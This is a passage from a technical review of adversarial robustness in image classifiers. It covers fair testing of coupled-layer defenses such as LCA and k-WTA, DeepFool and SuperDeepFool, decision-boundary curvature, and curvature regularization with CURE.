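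They tested the networks on images with the kinds of random noise that cameras and data transmission produce. In a small convolutional network for MNIST, the rule raised average accuracy under noise from 76.4% to 91.7% but lowered accuracy on clean images by about one point. Gains for a larger residual network on CIFAR-10 were below ten points.

A much simpler rule, which mixes a blurred copy of each layer's input into its output, worked nearly as well. With this rule, Cohen and Gilmore measured accuracy under noise of between 87.2% and 90.9%, depending on the strength of the blur. They therefore attribute the resistance to noise to letting a layer's input regulate its output, not to the Game of Life rule in particular.

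Blurring also shows why such gains need not carry over to attacks. Averaging nine neighbouring pixels reduces independent noise to a third of its size, because positive and negative changes partly cancel. But it does nothing to a perturbation that raises all nine pixels by the same amount, and an attacker who knows about the blur can choose such perturbations. Robustness to attacks can even fall while robustness to noise rises. In the sound experiments of Dibbo and colleagues, the network with one LCA layer resisted noise better than the ordinary network but resisted PGD much worse.

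### What a fair test needs

The networks in a comparison should be about equally accurate on unaltered inputs. Otherwise, a difference under attack may only reflect a difference in accuracy that already existed. In the sound experiments, the network with two LCA layers was 8.4 points more accurate than the ordinary one before any attack, after the same short training. Cohen and Gilmore trained one set of fully connected networks until each pair was equally accurate on unaltered inputs. The rule still helped on three of four data sets, mostly against one type of noise, and made no clear difference on the fourth. The result also depended on the length of training, because the ordinary networks kept becoming more robust.

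A gradient attack should include the coupling. In an LCA, it should differentiate through the recurrent computation, including the way the perturbation changes the inhibition. When both units in the earlier two-unit example are active, an attack that treats inhibition as fixed would start 37 degrees from the correct direction, which might make the network look more robust than it is. Once a network has settled, a tester can check backpropagation through a limited number of time steps against the exact Jacobian.

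The omission can be far more serious in other designs. When Cohen and Gilmore blocked the part of the gradient that passes through the rule in a ten-layer fully connected ConwayNet, the typical derivative for a pixel fell from about 4 × 10⁻² to 4 × 10⁻¹³. An attack that ignored the rule would therefore have almost no gradient to follow.

Even the correct gradient can be uninformative, as it was for k-WTA, so a fair test also needs gradient-free attacks that query the coupled network directly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* notes that an attack that sees only the final label can match a gradient attack if it runs long enough. The paper also criticises the original k-WTA tests for using too few steps and no repeated attempts, since repetition alone can lower accuracy by 10% or more. Some attacks in those tests minimised l2 distance, although the budget was in l-infinity.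 A plot of accuracy against budget would have helped expose the gradient masking.

To find out whether the coupling causes a gain, a tester also needs a control that lacks the coupling but is otherwise the same. For sparse coding, this could be a pointwise layer with the LCA's weights and threshold. The blur in the ConwayNet experiments served a similar purpose and changed the interpretation of the result.

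Finally, coupled layers should be compared with current adversarial training. The adversarially trained ReLU network in the k-WTA experiments reached 43.6% on CIFAR-10. Networks of the same type with tuned pointwise activations reached about 55% under AutoAttack with the same budget in the 2026 experiments of Yu and colleagues. Even if the 50.7% first reported for k-WTA had been correct, it would no longer be an advantage.

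In the LCANets experiments on CIFAR-10, adding an LCA layer to adversarially trained networks made them more robust to both corruptions and attacks. This is the most promising practical result for sparse coding, because it improves on a defence that already works. But k-WTA also seemed to improve adversarial training until it was tested with an attack designed to handle its jumps, so the LCA combination needs to be tested with an attack designed for it too.

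## The curvature of a classifier's decision boundary

The size of the smallest successful perturbation is the distance from the image to the nearest decision boundary. The boundary's shape determines in how many other directions a small perturbation can also reach it.

Let i be the class that a network correctly assigns to an image x, let j be another class, and let F = fᵢ − fⱼ be the difference between their logits. F is positive at x, and the boundary between the two classes is the iso-response surface F = 0.

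### The shortest perturbation

If a sphere centered at x grows until it first touches the decision boundary, the shortest l2 perturbation to the boundary runs along the radius to the point of contact. The sphere and the boundary share a tangent plane at that point, and the radius is perpendicular to it. The perturbation is therefore parallel to the gradient of F at the boundary point, which can differ from the gradient at x.

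Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, estimated this perturbation by treating F as linear. Setting F(x) + ∇F·δ to zero gives the shortest solution

δ = −F(x)∇F/‖∇F‖₂², with length |F(x)|/‖∇F‖₂

The distance from an input to the decision boundary of a single linear unit is exactly |z|/‖w‖₂. In a network, using the gradient in place of w gives only an estimate, so DeepFool steps to the estimated boundary, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the label changes. With several classes, it estimates the distance to the boundary with each wrong class and steps towards the nearest one. It then lengthens the total perbturbation by 2% to make sure that the input crosses the boundary.

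For GoogLeNet, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's Euclidean length, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. This comparison favours DeepFool, because FGSM is designed for the l-infinity norm and used a single ε, large enough to fool the network on 90% of images. On a CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.3%, close to the 2.4% for the much slower method of Szegedy and colleagues.

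The linear estimate can overstate the distance to a circular boundary. Let F = 1 − x₁² − x₂², so that the boundary is a circle of radius 1. The point (0.5, 0) is 0.5 from the boundary, but F there is 0.75 and the gradient has length 1, so the estimate is 0.75. DeepFool steps from this point to (1.25, 0), where the label has changed, and stops with a perturbation that is 50% too long. The gradient's length doubles between the starting point and the boundary, so F reaches zero sooner than estimated.

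The earlier formula for the smallest perturbation of a curved function corrects the error. The second derivative of F is −2 in every direction, so with ν = 2 and c = 0.75 the formula gives exactly 0.5.

The error depends on how the gradient changes between the image and the boundary, not only on the boundary's shape. The function 1 − √(x₁² + x₂²) has the same circular boundary, but its gradient has length 1 everywhere except at the origin, so the linear estimate is exact.

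The gradient can also change direction between the starting point and the boundary. Suppose the boundary is the ellipse x₁² + 2x₂² = 6 and the attack starts at (1, 1). The initial gradient direction is 63 degrees from the horizontal axis, while the shortest perturbation lies at 68 degrees. A straight path along the initial gradient direction reaches the boundary after 0.549, barely longer than the shortest path of 0.548. The linear estimate of the distance, 0.671, is 22% too high.

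*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) found that DeepFool's perturbations typically went past the decision boundary of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and that many did not meet it at a right angle. The paper's attack runs DeepFool until it crosses the boundary, keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along the gradient there, and repeats if necessary. This reduced the median perturbation size on CIFAR-10 from 0.15 to 0.10, but required 32 gradient computations instead of 14.

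### Principal curvatures

The curvature of a surface at a point is measured along a direction v in the tangent plane. Slicing the surface along v, perpendicular to that plane, gives a curve. If the circle that best fits this curve near the point has radius R, the curvature along v is 1/R. A tube of radius R has curvature 1/R around its circumference and 0 along its length. These are its principal curvatures, the largest and smallest curvatures at the point, and their directions are perpendicular. For a classifier of colour images with 3,072 numbers each, the decision boundary has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point.

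For a tangent direction v of length 1, the curvature of the boundary is

κ(v) = −vᵀ(∇²F)v/‖∇F‖₂

Under this sign convention, a boundary with positive curvature bends around the image, and one with negative curvature bends away from it. The table gives the distance from the image to three boundaries, each 0.5 away at its nearest point, along straight lines at different angles from the shortest perturbation.

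| Boundary | 0° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle of radius 1 around the image's side | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Straight line | 0.5 | 0.71 | never reached |
| Circle of radius 1 on the far side | 0.5 | never reached | never reached |

Positive curvature therefore makes a boundary easier to reach in directions other than the best one, even though the shortest distance is the same.

*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli et al., 2017) measured the curvature of the decision boundaries of two small CIFAR-10 networks at the boundary point nearest to each of 1,000 images. The boundaries were almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few, with a bias towards negative curvature. Part of this bias may be geometric, because positive curvature at the nearest boundary point cannot exceed 1 divided by the distance to the image, while negative curvature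 has no such limit. If the positive curvature were any greater, the boundary would come closer to the image somewhere else.

The decision boundary curved along many of the same directions for different images. Fawzi and colleagues collected 200 of these directions from 100 training images. The component of random perturbations within their span was 25% as long as the whole perturbation, compared with 60% to 64% for adversarial perturbations.

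The formulas for the gradient and the second derivatives help explain this overlap. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, derive the second derivatives for networks of any depth. With one hidden layer, if uₖ is the difference between unit k's readout weights for the two classes, then

∇F = Σₖ uₖg'(zₖ)wₖ and ∇²F = Σₖ uₖg''(zₖ)wₖwₖᵀ

Both sums contain the same weight vectors and the same readout differences. A unit contributes to the curvature along v in proportion to (wₖ·v)². For a random direction in n dimensions, this factor is on average only ‖wₖ‖₂²/n. The curvature is therefore concentrated in directions that the first layer responds to strongly, which a gradient attack also uses.

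Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found that the directions in which networks are most vulnerable are also the ones they use to classify images, so a network cannot simply stop responding to them.

Shared curvature may also explain universal perturbations. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi et al., 2017) proved that small universal perturbations exist if the boundary bends around most images in a shared set of directions. A random vector from the span of these directions is then likely to be a universal perturbation. Unlike the explanation based on a common gradient direction, this one does not require the shortest perturbations for different images to be similar.

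### Fifty directions to the boundary

Paiton and colleagues (2026) measured how many perpendicular directions lead to a nearby boundary. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and two architectures, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70. One copy of each network was trained normally and the other adversarially. For each image, an optimiser searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then for the shortest one perpendicular to the first, and so on, up to 50 perturbations. The search is approximate, so the lengths are upper bounds on the minimum distances.

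The table shows the accuracy of the two ResNet-50 networks after perturbations of a given l2 length along the first or the tenth direction alone. Without a perturbation, the ordinary network was 95% accurate and the adversarially trained one 91%.

| Length | Ordinary, 1st | Ordinary, 10th | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 84% | 86% | 91% |
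| 0.25 | 2% | 10% | 80% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65% | 87% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 74% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 17% |

The distance increased most over the first few directions and slowly after that. In the ordinary network, perturbations were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction, while in the adversarially trained one they became noticeable at about the twentieth.

Paiton and colleagues found 50 adversarial directions for every image, which is evidence that these networks are not linear near the images. A linear classifier with ten classes has only nine boundaries around an image. If pixel limits play no role, the search can find at most nine directions for such a classifier, because a perturbation perpendicular to all nine gradients never reaches a boundary.

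Paiton and colleagues also sampled 100 random directions within the space spanned by the perturbations. The distance to the boundary varied smoothly and was usually not much greater than along the perturbations. They conclude that adversarial examples do not lie in isolated pockets or behind sharp spikes in the boundary. However, they left out directions in which the boundary lay outside the permitted pixel range. In some cases this excluded more than half of the sample for the ordinary network, so the averages may make the boundary look closer than it is.

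*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* measures the dimension of the class regions that decision boundaries separate. It started with images of random noise and changed each one until an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigned it to a chosen class with 90% confidence. The resulting images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 input dimensions, compared with roughly 20 for natural images of one class. Among 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional class regions were more robust.

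This is consistent with a boundary that is close in many directions, but the two measurements are not independent. If a small change can move noise into any class, the final images will be almost as varied as the starting noise.

### Curvature after adversarial training

Paiton and colleagues measured curvature for 50 of the images, using ten directions for each. The second derivatives of ReLU networks are zero or undefined, so the researchers trained networks with ELU units, which output their input z when it is positive and eᶻ − 1 when it is negative.

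Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. In the ordinary network, the average curvature near the images tended to be negative, as Fawzi and colleagues had found. Curvature was much larger within the space spanned by adversarial perturbations than within random subspaces, which agrees with the formula for ∇²F. On average, the boundary was less curved at points between two test images than at points reached by adversarial perturbations.

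Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and made it flatter, particularly in the adversarial directions. The training method had a larger effect than the architecture. Tests on MNIST and a smaller curvature test on WideResNet-70 gave largely consistent results.

Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier studies used incorrect curvature formulas, because the formulas give wrong values for a sphere. The problem is minor for the formula in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016). A sphere of radius 1 in five dimensions has four principal curvatures, all equal to 1. The formula returns these four values and an extra zero for the direction perpendicular to the surface, and this zero accounts for all of the reported average error of 0.2. Another version, which also appears in the paper by Fawzi and colleagues, omits a division by the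 gradient's length and can give seriously wrong values.

### Training for lower curvature

The flattening could be a cause of robustness or a side effect of adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, tested this by reducing curvature without training on adversarial examples. Their method, CURE, adds the penalty

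‖∇L(x + hd) − ∇L(x)‖₂²

to the training loss. Here d is the sign of the loss gradient, rescaled to length 1, and h is a small step. The penalty is large if the gradient changes quickly along a direction that an attacker is likely to use.

They fine-tuned ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with this penalty for 20 passes through the data, then attacked them with 20-step PGD at an l-infinity budget of 8/255:

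| Network and test | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no attack | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, no attack | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

Increasing PGD to 100 steps lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only to 41.1%, and its accuracy under a gradient-free attack was 44.5%. Gradient masking is therefore an unlikely explanation, although these tests predate AutoAttack.

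The experiment shows that a penalty on changes in the gradient can produce much of the benefit of adversarial training. It is weaker evidence about the boundary itself, because CURE penalises the curvature of the loss. With two classes, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᶠ), where the exponent is −F, and its second derivatives are

∇²L = s(F)s(−F)∇F∇Fᵀ − s(−F)∇²F

where s is the sigmoid. The first term is not zero even if F is linear and the boundary perfectly flat. It grows with the squared length of the gradient, so CURE may make a network more robust partly by shortening the gradient of F.

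The average cosine between the loss gradient and the direction of greatest loss curvature was 0.43 in the ordinary network and 0.90 after fine-tuning on adversarial examples. For a linear F it would be 1, because only the first term would remain. These values also suggest that much of the curvature left after adversarial fine-tuning may come from the loss function rather than from a curved boundary.

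Singla and Feizi avoided this ambiguity by penalising an upper bound on the second derivatives of F. The bound also limits how quickly F can fall, which gives a guaranteed distance to the boundary. Their two-layer network reached 69.8% certified accuracy on MNIST, compared with 45.0% for an earlier interval-based method. However, a smaller bound makes robustness easier to prove as well as to achieve, so the gain in certified accuracy may not equal the gain in actual robustness.

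These results need not contradict Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. A linear function is vulnerable when its gradient is large compared with its output, as in the nearly linear random networks discussed earlier. For the same output and gradient at the image, curvature that makes F fall faster brings the boundary even closer. A robust network needs a gradient that is small enough at the image and stays small on the way to the boundary.

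### Curved units and flat boundaries

The 2020 sparse coding study by Paiton and others associated robustness with units whose iso-response surfaces bend away from the origin. This is consistent with robust classifiers having flatter decision boundaries, because the two findings concern different functions. An iso-response surface is a set of inputs for which a single unit's output aₖ is constant, while the decision boundary is determined by F, which combines the outputs of all the units.

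If a linear readout follows the layer, then F = Σₖ uₖaₖ plus a constant, and

∇²F = Σₖ uₖ∇²aₖ

The readout differences uₖ can be positive or negative, so the curvatures of different units can cancel. For example, the two normalised units from the beginning have outputs x₁²/(1 + x₁² + x₂²) and x₂²/(1 + x₁² + x₂²). The iso-response curves of both units are hyperbolas that bend away from the origin. But if the classifier chooses the class with the more active unit, its boundary for positive inputs is the straight line x₁ = x₂.

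A classifier can also have a curved boundary when all its units have flat iso-response surfaces. For example, the function x₁² + 2x₂² is a weighted sum of two such pointwise units, but a classifier that compares it with 6 has an ellipse as its boundary. Whether the units' surfaces are curved therefore does not determine whether the boundary is curved.

Exo-origin and endo-origin curvature describe bending relative to the origin, whereas the sign of a decision boundary's curvature depends on the position of the image. For example, a circle around the origin always has endo-origin curvature, but as a decision boundary it has positive curvature for an image inside it and negative curvature for an image outside.

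Other work uses "curvature" for different quantities. Yu and colleagues varied the second derivative of the activation function, which is only one factor in ∇²F. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) measures the curvature of the path that a network's internal representations follow as its input changes. Adversarial training made this path much straighter in ResNet-50 but not in the smaller AlexNet. A straighter path does not by itself imply a flatter decision boundary.

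To connect the curvature of units with that of the boundary, researchers would have to measure both in the same classifier. For a coupled layer followed by any number of other layers, the chain rule gives

∇²F = Σₖ (∂F/∂aₖ)∇²aₖ + JᵀKJ

where J is the Jacobian of the coupled layer and K contains the second derivatives of F with respect to that layer's outputs. The first term is the contribution of the units' curved responses, and the second comes from the layers above. In tangent directions at the nearest boundary point, dividing each term by −‖∇F‖₂ gives its contribution to the boundary's curvature.

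How curvature affects the size of the shortest perturbation δ depends on the same two terms, taken along δ. If δᵀ(∇²F)δ is positive on the way to the boundary, F falls more and more slowly, and the attacker has to go further than the linear estimate. If it is negative, as in the circle example, the boundary is closer than the estimate. If the first term's contribution were positive, the units' curvature itself would make the attack harder.

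An LCA is linear within each region where its active set stays fixed, so its second derivatives there are zero. Measuring curvature would therefore require comparing gradients over a finite step, as CURE does, with steps long enough for the active set to change. Repeating the measurement on a pointwise layer with the same weights and threshold would show how much of the difference in distance comes from competition between the units.
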